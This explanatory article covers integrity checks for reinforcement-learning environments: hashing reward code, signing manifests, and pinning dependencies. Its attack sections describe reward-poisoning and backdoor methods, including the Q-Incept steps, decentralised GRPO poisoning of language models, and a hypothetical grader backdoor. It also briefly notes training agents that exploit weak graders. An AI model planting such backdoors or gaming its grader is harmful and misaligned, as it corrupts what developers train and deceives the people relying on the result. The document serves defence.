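# Integrity Checks on Rewards and Environments in Reinforcement-Learning Training

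## What reinforcement learning trusts, and what hashes and signatures can show

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and scoring what happens. The model, called the agent, takes an action. The environment, usually a program, changes in response and returns an observation and a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. The agent learns about its goal only from these rewards and observations, so a person who can change the code that produces either one can change the resulting model without editing the model itself.

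Integrity checks test whether that code and the files around it match the versions somebody approved. The methods come mostly from software supply-chain security, which tries to ensure that the program a user installs is the one its makers published. People have only recently begun using them on reinforcement-learning environments, and few have measured how well they work there.

### The loop and its symbols

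The standard formal description is a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of possible states of the environment, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function T gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, when the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward function R turns a state and an action into a number. The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. Notation varies. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, writes P for the transitions, while *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses T for the number of steps a task may last.

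One attempt at a task, from reset to final reward, is an episode (many sources write "rollout"). Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The return feeds straight into the update. In REINFORCE, the simple training method that Liu uses, each step moves the agent's parameters in proportion to

(G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability. The baseline b is a learned estimate of the expected return from that state. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above b and less likely if it is below. Suppose the baseline is 0.3 and a faulty reward function scores a failed attempt 1 instead of 0. The multiplier on the gradient changes from −0.3 to +0.7, so training strengthens actions it should have weakened,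 and nothing later in the update corrects the error.

Agents built on language models rarely see the whole state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a text game, where the agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden but cannot see the full map. The formal description therefore also includes a set of observations. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training such agents, the observation is the whole input to the model, and an action is everything the model writes in a single call. This makes the state definition another thing to trust. It specifies what the agent observes and how the pipeline encodes it, including data schemas and the constants that rescale numerical inputs.

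### An example environment

Consider a small Python library whose date parser wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years. The agent gets a terminal and has to repair the parser. The example is invented, but its core follows a format in real use, the one in Harbor's *Overview*. Harbor is an open-source tool for packaging agent tasks, and it defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script in one directory. The leap-year environment has five parts:

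- a container image, which is a packaged file system holding the operating system, Python and the faulty library;
- a task file, `instruction.md`, with the text that the agent reads at the start;
- a grader, meaning a reward function that checks finished work (some sources call it a verifier): here `tests/test.sh`, which runs the twelve tests in `tests/test_outputs.py`;
- an observation schema, `observation.json`, under which the agent receives the exit code of each command and the last 10,000 characters of its output;
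- a reward configuration, `reward.toml`, which pays 1 if all twelve tests pass and 0 otherwise, with γ set to 1.

Each of these stored files is an environment artifact. Set against the formal symbols, they line up as follows.

| Symbol | What implements it in a pipeline | In the leap-year environment |
|---|---|---|
| S | the simulator's memory, or a container's files and processes | the running container |
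| A | an action schema or a list of tools | shell commands |
| Observations | schema, truncation rules, normalization constants | `observation.json` |
| T | simulator code, or the programs installed in the container | the shell, Python and the library |
| R | grader code or a learned reward model, with its configuration | `test.sh`, `test_outputs.py`, `reward.toml` |
| γ | a number in the training configuration | `reward.toml` |
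| Starting state | task data and container image | `instruction.md` and the image |

An episode begins when the trainer calls a reset function. In the set-up that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes (TRL is a widely used training library), this starts a fresh sandbox, an isolated machine, and returns the instruction. The agent then issues commands until it stops or runs out of time. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, the tests enter the sandbox only after the agent has finished. The test script runs them and, in the layout that *Meta-Task* (2026) uses, writes 1 or 0 to a file named `reward.txt`. The trainer reads this file and has no other information about whether the repair was good.

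In real pipelines, the code and data that determine R may be spread across several places. OpenEnv's *Concepts*, the guide to a shared interface for such environments, places reward computation inside the environment and rules out external code. Yet Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) assigns reward definitions to separate specialist libraries and lists support for external rewards as future work; the project's documentation still labels it experimental. Harbor lets a task combine Python checks with criteria in configuration files, some of which have a language model rate readability on a five-point scale, and averages the scores. Editing one of these files can change the reward without any change to the test code. Where a learned reward model does the scoring, a large file of weights needs protection, and nobody can review it by reading. Anyone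 listing the reward code has to trace the reward back from the trainer, since no single folder is sure to contain all of it.

### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line script or a container image. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the simplest use, which is to compute a file's digest when storing it, compute it again on retrieval, and compare the two. If one character of `test.sh` has changed, the digests differ. A list of files and their digests is called a manifest.

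There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. Security depends on nobody being able to find such files, and NIST's *Hash Functions* distinguishes two forms of this security. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different one with the same digest. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

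Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance protect against different attackers. An intruder who wants to replace the approved `test.sh` has to match a digest already on record, which takes a second preimage. A supplier who writes the grader can prepare a harmless version and a harmful one together, adjust both until their digests match, then submit the harmless one for approval and ship the other. This requires only a collision, which takes far less computation to find. NIST puts the strength of SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions, or roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. Against second preimages, its strength is 256 bits minus a small correction for the file's length, which is 24 bits for a 1 GiB image and leaves 232. Both attacks are out of reach. For the older function MD5, however, an ordinary PC can find collisions in seconds. SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits against collisions, and NIST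 disallowed it for making digital signatures at the end of 2013.

A digest protects against tampering only if the attacker cannot replace it too, so the manifest that stores it also needs protection. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, presents a Python library that checks saved models before loading them, and points out that if an attacker replaces both a file and its unprotected digest, the two will still match.

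A message authentication code is one way to protect the manifest. The party that writes the manifest and the party that checks it share a secret key K, and the writer attaches a tag, t = HMAC_K(M), computed from the key and the manifest M. Nobody can feasibly make a valid tag for an altered manifest without K, but anyone who holds K can, including every machine that only checks tags. In Dhekne's eight trust-boundary scenarios, the library accepted a forgery by a legitimate key holder, as expected from its design. If a thousand worker machines share one key, a thief could forge an approval from any of them. Separate keys limit the damage, but their number grows quickly. NIST counts 499,500 keys for a thousand parties if every pair has its own.

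Public-key signatures remove the difficulty by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and hands out a public key, which can only check them. This suits training better because many machines check signatures, and those machines are often the least protected. An attacker who takes over a worker holding only the public key cannot use it to approve a new grader.

### Four questions that need different evidence

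A digest can show whether the bytes have changed, as long as the pipeline refers to files by digest and not by name. Docker's *Image digests* warns that people can reuse or change tags, the readable names of container images, whereas a digest always refers to the same content. Not every pipeline uses digests. Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* has each dataset list its tasks with the SHA-256 digest of each task archive, but the sample manifest in OpenEnv's guide names its image `my-env:latest`, and a Harbor loader that Meridian Labs documents follows the "latest" tag unless the user pins a version. Matching digests also don't cover files outside the manifest. A saved model can stay identical while somebody upgrades the packages that run it, so Dhekne records package versions beside the digest.

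To check who approved a set of bytes, the pipeline needs a signature, which shows that the holder of a certain private key signed them. It doesn't show whether the approval was wise. Before training the coding agent in *Train What You Deploy* (2026), its developers ran 14,601 environment instances through the real execution path. They marked 6.9% of one task collection invalid, including 5.9% that failed the check of their own starting state. No attacker was involved, and a signature over those tasks would still have verified.

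*Are they the current version?* Suppose the first release of the leap-year grader had a hole that let an agent pass by deleting the date check, and the team has since fixed it. If someone serves the old release, its bytes are intact and its signature is genuine, so neither a digest nor a signature detects this rollback. *Security*, from The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, lists this attack and related ones. In a freeze attack, the client keeps receiving files it has already seen, with no sign that newer ones exist. In a mix-and-match attack, it receives files that never belonged together, such as the new grader with last month's image. The client can defend against these attacks by refusing anything older than what it has already seen, letting trust expire unless someone renews it, and checking the set of files as a whole.

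Digests, signatures and version rules apply to files, so they cannot show that a particular piece of code produced a particular reward. A machine can hold the approved grader, verify it correctly and still report a 1 that the grader never wrote. Evidence of what happened has to come from a record of the run, from re-execution (running the recorded steps again to see whether the same states and rewards come out) or from attestation (a signed statement about, for instance, which code a machine loaded). Liu combines the first two. Hashes link the log entries, so that a later edit breaks the chain, and a separate program replays the recorded actions from the recorded starting seeds. Liu notes that replay verifies the record but "cannot establish that the recorder was honest". His tests covered two small control tasks on a single hardware and software configuration. A terminal session with clocks,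 network traffic and parallel processes is probably much harder to replay exactly.

### Who might alter something

Digests and signatures work best against an outside intruder who has broken into a storage account, a registry or a network connection but holds no signing key. The intruder may attempt poisoning, which means altering rewards, observations, data or environment behaviour so that training produces what the attacker wants.

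A growing number of suppliers write environments that other people train on. In March 2026, Harbor opened a self-service registry where users can publish tasks for anyone to run (Harbor, 2026). A dishonest supplier doesn't need to tamper with a file, because the original file is already harmful. Dhekne states that his own library will pass an artifact that was malicious when first recorded.

Insiders can alter a grader before approval, or may hold a signing key. TUF limits the damage they can do by requiring signatures from several keys and by giving each party authority over only certain files. A dishonest employee then needs colleagues to sign too, which offers little protection if they sign without reading.

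An untrusted worker machine is harder to deal with. Episodes often run on rented or remote hardware, and whoever controls that hardware also controls the checking program. Dhekne does not claim to protect against such an adversary, and no purely local check can. It helps to have evidence from outside the machine owner's control, such as re-execution on a second machine or an attestation signed by protected hardware.

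Finally, the agent being trained runs commands inside the environment. Training pushes it toward whatever raises the reward, including exploiting leaked solutions or weak graders, as *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports of coding environments. The agent needs no key to change the running copy, and it can do so after every stored file has passed its check. This is one reason Harbor (2026) added an option in May to grade in a separate sandbox.

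## Attacks that alter rewards, observations or environment code

An attacker can change what a model learns by altering a stored file, a package that the environment installs, a message between two machines, or the memory of a running program. Comparing digests reveals changes to stored files and many packages, but almost none to messages or memory, because their contents are new in every run and there is no approved version to compare them with. It also can't detect task data that a supplier poisoned before the environment was approved, because the digests match from the start.

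### Replacing the task with an altered one

Reward poisoning replaces the task (S, A, R, T, γ) with an altered one whose reward function R′ and transition function T′ suit the attacker. The training algorithm can stay unchanged. It still searches for behaviour that earns a high return, but it finds behaviour that does well under R′ and T′. An attacker can produce R′ by editing the grader or by changing the rewards after the grader computes them.

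Most research on the subject concerns backdoors, meaning behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a video game the trigger might be a small patch of pixels. Write δ(s) for the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ for the action the attacker wants, π for a normally trained agent and π⁺ for the poisoned one. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker two aims:

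- **Attack success:** make π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), averaged over states, as large as possible, so that the agent takes the chosen action whenever it sees the trigger.
- **Unchanged ordinary performance:** make |V_π⁺(s) − V_π(s)|, averaged over states without the trigger, as small as possible. Here V is the expected return in the original task.

Because of the second aim, the finished agent's score will look normal, so developers learn little from measuring it. In the leap-year environment, for example, an attacker could alter the grader so that it behaves as approved unless the instruction mentions a certain customer. When the instruction does mention that customer, the grader would give a reward of 1 only if the repair also imports a package the attacker owns. The agent would still learn to fix date parsers. The share of training steps that the attacker alters is called β, and a small β helps with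 both stealth and ordinary performance.

### What one forged reward does

Many developers train language-model agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so it needs no learned baseline. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, the number that multiplies its gradient:

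A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the agent attempts the leap-year repair eight times and succeeds once. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failed one gets about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, arrives at 2.47 and −0.35.)

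If all eight attempts fail and somebody changes one of the zeros to a 1, the arithmetic is the same, and that failed repair gets an advantage of 2.65. Without the forgery, all eight rewards would have been equal, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

Forging a larger reward doesn't help the attacker here. A reward of 1,000 among seven zeros also yields an advantage of 2.65, because the standard deviation grows with the reward. Forging more rewards lowers the advantage of each rewarded attempt, to 1.73 for two and 1.00 for four. But if those attempts share the behaviour the attacker wants, their combined advantage matters more, and it peaks at 4.00 when half the group is rewarded. In both cases, ordinary rewards of 0 and 1 are enough for the attack, and they look unremarkable in a log.

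*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents that uses GRPO on suites made of a container, a task definition and a grader. The attackers first fine-tune a model on poisoned examples, which reduces its coding ability. They then restore that ability with reinforcement learning, and can shape the reward to keep the backdoor's success rate steady during this training. They also turn off the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point, because here the starting point is the damaged model.

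Rule-based rewards remove one route of attack, the poisoning of human preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to this poisoning because it uses no such labels. But the paper assumes a trusted compute provider, and removing the labels does not protect the code that computes the reward r or the path r takes to the trainer.

### Changes to stored files

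The most direct attack is to edit `test.sh`, the payment rule in `reward.toml` or the truncation rule in `observation.json` where the pipeline stores them. An attacker can also edit the simulator so that it produces altered observations itself. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), the environments generated the poisoned observations, and the agent learned the hidden behaviour as a second task alongside its original one. The paper argues that this method allows triggers that an eavesdropper would find hard to insert, such as a pattern that arises when several agents interact.

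Comparing digests reveals any such edit if the original digest was recorded before the edit and the attacker could not rewrite the record. The comparison misses edits that the agent or another process makes to the running copy after the check. It also does not help in a case like *Kerkoporta*, where the attacker runs the training and therefore the check.

### Changes to a dependency

A dependency is a package that a program needs to run, usually written by somebody else. The leap-year grader depends on Python and a test runner, and the library under repair may bring in dozens more packages. Any of them can affect the reward, because a package can install a file ending in `.pth` in Python's package folder. Python processes these files every time it starts, and they can contain code. When `test.sh` starts Python to run the twelve tests, that code runs in the same process before the first test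 and could replace the function that reports failures. `test.sh` and `test_outputs.py` would still match their approved digests, because neither file changes.

Attackers used such hooks repeatedly in 2026. Reports of these attacks describe stolen credentials but no altered rewards, so they show that attackers can get the access needed to alter rewards, but not whether anyone has used it against training. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used package for calling language models, to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, the second version ran its code whenever any Python process started, even if the process didn't use LiteLLM. It also tried to spread across Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines often used to run training jobs.

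PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the compromised LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 258,000 in that time. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs simply fetched the newest version. The attackers had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised earlier. The same campaign also compromised the telnyx package for 3 hours 42 minutes.

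Other compromises were shorter. The one most relevant to people who train models affected PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training code. The compromised versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, appeared on 30 April and stayed up for 42 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). In an advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the developers told users to return to 2.6.1 and said the cause was still under investigation.

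A team that pins its dependencies by digest would have avoided all of this if it had recorded the digests earlier. Its lock file lists the digest of each package's exact archive, so the installer fetches the old archive and rejects anything else.

Pinning only the version number is weaker than pinning hashes. A release on PyPI can hold several files, for different platforms and Python versions, and until July 2026 a project's owner could add files to a release of any age. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to a version that teams had trusted for years. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced the 14-day limit and said that PyPI knew of no abuse. In *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a related discussion among Python developers, one participant noted that the change gives more protection to users who pin old versions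 instead of hashes. The common command `pip freeze` has the same weakness because it records names and versions without hashes.

Digest pinning fails when the team records the wrong digest. Lock files eventually need refreshing, and Hopper (2026) points out that any automated build that ran an upgrade during the Lightning window picked up the bad archive. The lock file would then contain the malicious version's digest and enforce it on every machine. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in, say, the last three days. A cooldown of that length would easily have covered the LiteLLM, telnyx and Lightning windows. It also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools skip the cooldown for those.

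Pinning also doesn't protect anything the lock file leaves out. Attackers published a malicious version of elementary-data, a monitoring package, on PyPI and as a container image at the same time, and Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* reports that both stayed up for about twelve hours. A team that locked its Python packages but fetched the image by a tag would still have been exposed. A grading script that runs `pip install pytest` has the same weakness, because the code it installs can change without changing the script's digest.

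In November an attacker compromised agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the two malicious versions still depended on the genuine core package, so the framework worked normally. In the second version the attacker even restored Microsoft's original start-up file and moved the hook to a new file with a harmless-looking name. A digest check on the core package would have passed, so the lock file has to cover every package in the environment, including those that the grader never calls.

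The attacker uploaded that second version after PyPI had quarantined the first, so removing a bad package evidently doesn't stop an attacker from uploading another. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, puts the two uploads roughly half an hour apart. The malware collected credentials for services including Docker and Hugging Face, which a thief could later use to replace container images or task data. It also tried to obtain fresh access tokens from cloud services. Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that changing stored passwords is therefore an incomplete response.

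Signatures and approvals also do little if the attacker takes over the process that issues them. The elementary-data attackers stole signing keys through a flaw in the project's automated build. After its March compromise, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's recommended method of publishing with short-lived tokens, but attackers compromised it again in October. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. A digest that a team had recorded in September would have kept the October version out regardless of who had approved it. *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this time the malware could also fetch and run further code after installation. A digest recorded at installation doesn't cover code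 that arrives later.

### Changes in transit between machines

In a distributed pipeline, observations, actions and rewards travel between the machine that runs the environment and the machine that trains the model. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, which alters this data. Their attacker cannot change the training algorithm or the network architecture. A strong attacker, such as a company that trains agents for customers, can change states, actions and rewards. A weak attacker, such as someone who supplies a tampered environment, can change only states and rewards.

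The attacker stamps a 3 × 3 pixel patch onto the game screen at regular intervals. If the agent then takes the target action, the attacker changes the reward to +1, and otherwise to −1. The strong attacker also forces the target action in half of the patched states, so that the agent experiences it often enough. Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, in six Atari games. With the patch on screen, the poisoned agents took the target action 99–100% of the time. In Breakout, they lost a life after about 24 patched frames on average, compared with 723 for a normal agent. Without the patch, they played as well as normal agents.

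Comparing file digests would not reveal an attacker who edits this traffic, since the files don't change. Message authentication codes or an encrypted connection would stop an intruder on the network, who lacks the keys, but not either attacker in *TrojDRL*, since both sit at one end of the connection and can authenticate whatever they send. If the weak attacker built the tampering into the environment's files after approval, it is a stored-file attack, which comparing digests does reveal.

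Blagoev and colleagues studied an attack in which even the rewards are genuine. In decentralised GRPO, several parties each generate answers and exchange them as text. Each party then scores all the answers with its own copy of the grader and updates its own model. A malicious party sends correct answers that also contain, for example, a meaningless phrase in the reasoning or an import of a library that the attacker controls. The graders check the format and the final answer, so they give these answers a reward of 1. Because GRPO applies a single advantage to every token of an answer, it reinforces the added text as much as the correct solution.

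In most of the experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models were small (1.5 billion parameters). After about 40 training iterations, the honest participants' models repeated the planted phrase in almost 100% of their answers. An attack that taught them 2 and 2 make 5 reached about 90%, and the code import attack exceeded 50%. When the attacker supplies a whole group of answers, Blagoev and colleagues expect the attack to work best if half are poisoned and the rest are gibberish. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the combined advantage is largest when half the group earns a reward.

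In this attack, digests of the grader, the tasks and the trainer would match on every honest machine. Two other defences worked better. One recomputes each received answer's probability under the receiver's own model and rejects unlikely answers, which mainly suits groups whose members all hold the same model. The other uses a language model to judge the answers. Together they stopped everything except correct answers whose only fault was being far too long.

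### Changes in memory

After an episode ends, its states, actions and rewards stay in the trainer's memory until the next update. Some algorithms keep them much longer in a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample repeatedly. Anyone who can write to this memory can change the task the agent learns without changing any file.

The attacker in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, NeurIPS 2024) waits until an episode is complete, then adds the trigger to a few of its states and recalculates their rewards, whereas TrojDRL's attacker has to decide at each step whether to interfere, before knowing how the episode will turn out. The new reward is higher for the target action and subtracts an estimate of everything the agent received afterwards, so the action's later consequences no longer affect its value. A correction to the preceding step's reward keeps the value of ordinary states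 unchanged.

SleeperNets reached an average success rate of 100% in six environments, including driving, robot navigation and stock trading. The poisoned agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. A version of TrojDRL that could alter only states and rewards had a 57.2% success rate in the hardest environment, a motorway-merging task. In Breakout, SleeperNets could reduce the share of altered steps to 0.001%.

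Rathbun and colleagues state that the attacker must have direct control over the training process, and defend this assumption by pointing to how common server breaches are. They also acknowledge that the attack's rewards can grow without limit, which is another weakness. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL together produced values from −5 to +6. A one-line range check would detect these values, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range.

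The "inception" attack of Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, presented at ICML 2025, keeps rewards inside the range. They use a small example to show why this is hard. In a starting state, action a leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action a⁺ ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, action a is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. An attacker who can give a reward of at most 1 cannot make a⁺ attractive, and forcing the agent to try a⁺ more often doesn't raise its value either. The attacker therefore changes the record of the agent's actions, replacing a with a⁺ but keeping the good consequences of a. With the attacker's reward of 1 added, a⁺ now appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10.

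The full method, Q-Incept, repeats a short procedure after each episode:

1. Estimate, with a separate value network, how much better or worse each action was than the agent's usual behaviour.
2. Pick a small share β of the steps, favouring very good and very bad ones, and add the trigger to their observations.
3. Where the action was a good one, overwrite it in the record with a⁺.
4. Set the reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is a⁺, and to the lowest if it is not.
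5. Adjust the previous step's reward to cancel the effect on ordinary states, and keep it within the observed range.

Rathbun and colleagues tested three attacks under the same reward limits in seven environments, with five random seeds each. The table shows success rates at the higher of two values of β.

| Environment | Steps altered (β) | Q-Incept | SleeperNets, limited | TrojDRL, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
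| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

SleeperNets had reached 100% on the motorway task with unlimited rewards, so limiting rewards does defend against the older attacks. The limits are less effective against Q-Incept, though its results still vary a good deal on the harder tasks. Halving β on CAGE-2 cut its success rate to 30.6%, and the standard deviation across runs on Highway Merge was 23 percentage points. When the attackers skipped the third step and left the recorded actions unchanged, success on CAGE-2 fell below 5%. All seven environments are games or small simulations with a fixed list of actions, so it is hard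 to say how well the method would carry over to a language model working in a terminal.

Attacks on the replay buffer need access to the trainer's memory, which file digests do not cover. In the inception attack, the simulator's source code is assumed to stay unchanged, and the grader and training program can also match their approved digests. The buffer's contents differ in every run, so nobody can approve a digest for them in advance. A training set of finished episodes stored on disk is an exception, because its owner can hash it once and check it before each use.

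Digests may still reveal how the attacker got in. One plausible route to the trainer's memory is a compromised package, since its start-up hook would run inside the training process with that process's full rights. Complete lock files for both the trainer and the environment would block that route, but they wouldn't stop an administrator or an intruder who attaches to the process directly.

An edit in memory normally lasts only as long as the program runs, and training a new model on a clean machine removes it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanentRL, an attack that exploits flaws in a component of the training system to plant a backdoor that survives even full retraining. Vyas and colleagues assume much less access than earlier attacks did, and report results on six Atari games that rival those of the best earlier attacks.

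A backdoor that returns after retraining is presumably outside the model's weights, in a component that each new run loads again. Comparing digests before the next run would reveal the backdoor if an attacker altered that component after the team recorded its digest, but not if the component arrived with the flaw, because the digests would then match.

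## Hashing reward functions, state definitions and environment files

Hashing one file is simple, but the leap-year environment consists of several files, a container image and some settings. To approve it as a whole, a team needs a single digest that changes whenever any part changes. The digest must also be the same on every machine where nothing has changed, and this requirement causes most of the practical problems.

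### From a directory to one digest

A program can compute such a digest in six steps:

1. List every file in the directory, including hidden ones.
2. Sort the list by path.
3. Put structured data, such as JSON, into a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing each value.
4. Hash each file.
5. Write a manifest with the path, size and digest of each file.
6. Hash the manifest.

In symbols, with H for the hash function:

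dᵢ = H(fileᵢ)

M = [(path₁, size₁, d₁), …, (pathₙ, sizeₙ, dₙ)]

D = H(M)

Sorting is necessary because file systems return names in different orders. The program should compare the raw bytes of the paths, since sorting rules differ between human languages. `tests/test.sh` comes before `tests/test_outputs.py` in byte order because the full stop has a lower code than the underscore. Many dictionary-style orders reverse them, which would change M and therefore D.

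The manifest of the leap-year environment might look like this (the sizes are invented, and a real manifest in canonical form would have no line breaks):

```
{"files":[
{"digest":"sha256:…","path":"instruction.md","size":412},
{"digest":"sha256:…","path":"observation.json","size":36},
{"digest":"sha256:…","path":"reward.toml","size":58},
{"digest":"sha256:…","path":"tests/test.sh","size":121},
{"digest":"sha256:…","path":"tests/test_outputs.py","size":2904}],
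"image":"sha256:…"}
```

If somebody edits `reward.toml`, its digest changes, which changes the manifest and therefore D. The team only has to protect D, usually by signing the manifest. Hashing the files separately and recording their paths also detects lines moved between files. If a program instead joined the contents of all the files and hashed the result, moving the last line of one file to the top of the next would leave the digest unchanged.

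When a worker machine checks its copy, it recomputes every digest and must also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list. For example, the common Python test runner pytest automatically loads any `conftest.py` it finds beside the tests. An attacker could add one that marks failed tests as passed, and all five listed files would still match their digests.

A manifest can also fix choices that aren't files. For its coding agent, *Train What You Deploy* froze the starting checkpoint, random seed, ordered task list, interaction budget and algorithm settings in one manifest before any run began. It also pinned the agent program by its SHA-256 digest.

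The digest has to be computed from the bytes that the machine is about to use. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models trained on competitive games, recorded a configurable label instead. Its audit compared twelve training summaries with twelve evaluation summaries and found a checkpoint trained under environment label A but evaluated under label B. The program read the environment's "commit hash" from a setting that users could override and that defaulted to B, so it could record B regardless of which code had run. *LocusRL* therefore does not treat the labels as measurements of what ran.

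### Same meaning, different digest

Suppose two people write `observation.json` for the leap-year environment:

```
{"exit_code": true, "max_chars": 10000}
{"max_chars": 1e4, "exit_code": true}
```

Both files specify the exit code and the last 10,000 characters of output. But their keys are in a different order and the number is formatted differently, so their digests differ. A program that loads and saves the file can cause the same differences even if no one meant to edit it.

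*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form of JSON that removes such differences. Its rules delete the whitespace between elements, sort the keys at every level, write each number in one way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encode the text as UTF-8. Both versions above become `{"exit_code":true,"max_chars":10000}`. The rules keep the order of lists, which may carry meaning. They also leave Unicode text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent still give different digests.

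Canonical forms can also cause problems. RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³. A program that reads the random seed 9007199254740993 as a double gets 9007199254740992, so two different seeds could have the same digest. The RFC recommends storing large integers as text. It also forbids duplicate keys. If a file contained `max_chars` twice, the checking program might use one value and the environment the other.

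Two files with the same canonical form can still behave differently in a particular program. Python reads `10000` as an integer and `1e4` as a floating-point number, and it raises an error if code slices a string using the second. Hashing live Python objects is also fragile. Datason is a library that does this with sorted keys, and its documentation, *Data Integrity & Verification*, lists floating-point precision and time zones among the likely causes of a mismatch.

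The simplest remedy is to canonicalize the file once, when the team approves the environment, and then store, distribute and run exactly those bytes. Workers can then hash the file without interpreting it first. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) specification for container images similarly recommends avoiding heavy processing before hashing. A parser that reads unapproved data gives an attacker one more program to exploit. RFC 8785 doesn't cover the format of `reward.toml`, so hashing that file's raw bytes is again the easiest choice.

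Line endings cause similar trouble. Windows programs often end a line with two characters where Linux programs use one, and the version-control tool Git can convert between them when it copies files. If it converts `test_outputs.py`, the digest changes but Python runs the tests as before. But the conversion can also stop `test.sh` from running on Linux, and it adds characters to the text the agent reads in `instruction.md`. Turning the conversion off is therefore safer than ignoring line endings in every file.

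### What identifies a reward function

The same source code can produce different rewards if settings change, such as those in Harbor's configuration files. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a language model trained with reinforcement learning, describes environments that can combine the scores of several reward functions using configurable weights.

These weights can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose the leap-year environment also scored readability, and the agent made two attempts. The first passes the tests but is hard to read, with scores of 1 and 0.2. The second fails the tests but is very easy to read, with scores of 0 and 1. With weights of 0.8 for tests and 0.2 for readability, the rewards are 0.84 and 0.20. Swapping the weights changes the rewards to 0.36 and 0.80 without changing the code of either reward function. In GRPO, a group of two attempts with unequal rewards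 always has advantages of +1 and −1, so training with the swapped weights strengthens the failed repair and weakens the working one.

The identity of a reward function therefore includes everything that can change its output:

| Component | How it can change the reward | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Grader code and tests | Different checks | Digest of each file |
| Dependencies | A new test runner skips or reports tests differently | Lock file with archive digests, image digest |
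| Configuration | Different weights, thresholds or time limits | Digest of the final settings, after any overrides |
| Randomness | A different sample of tests | Seed, random-number generator and its version |
| Learned reward model | Different scores for the same answer | Digests of weights and tokenizer, numerical precision |
| Judge prompt | Different criteria or examples | Digest of the full template |
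| Judge sampling | More or less random verdicts, shortened replies | Temperature, length limit, digest of the code that extracts the score |

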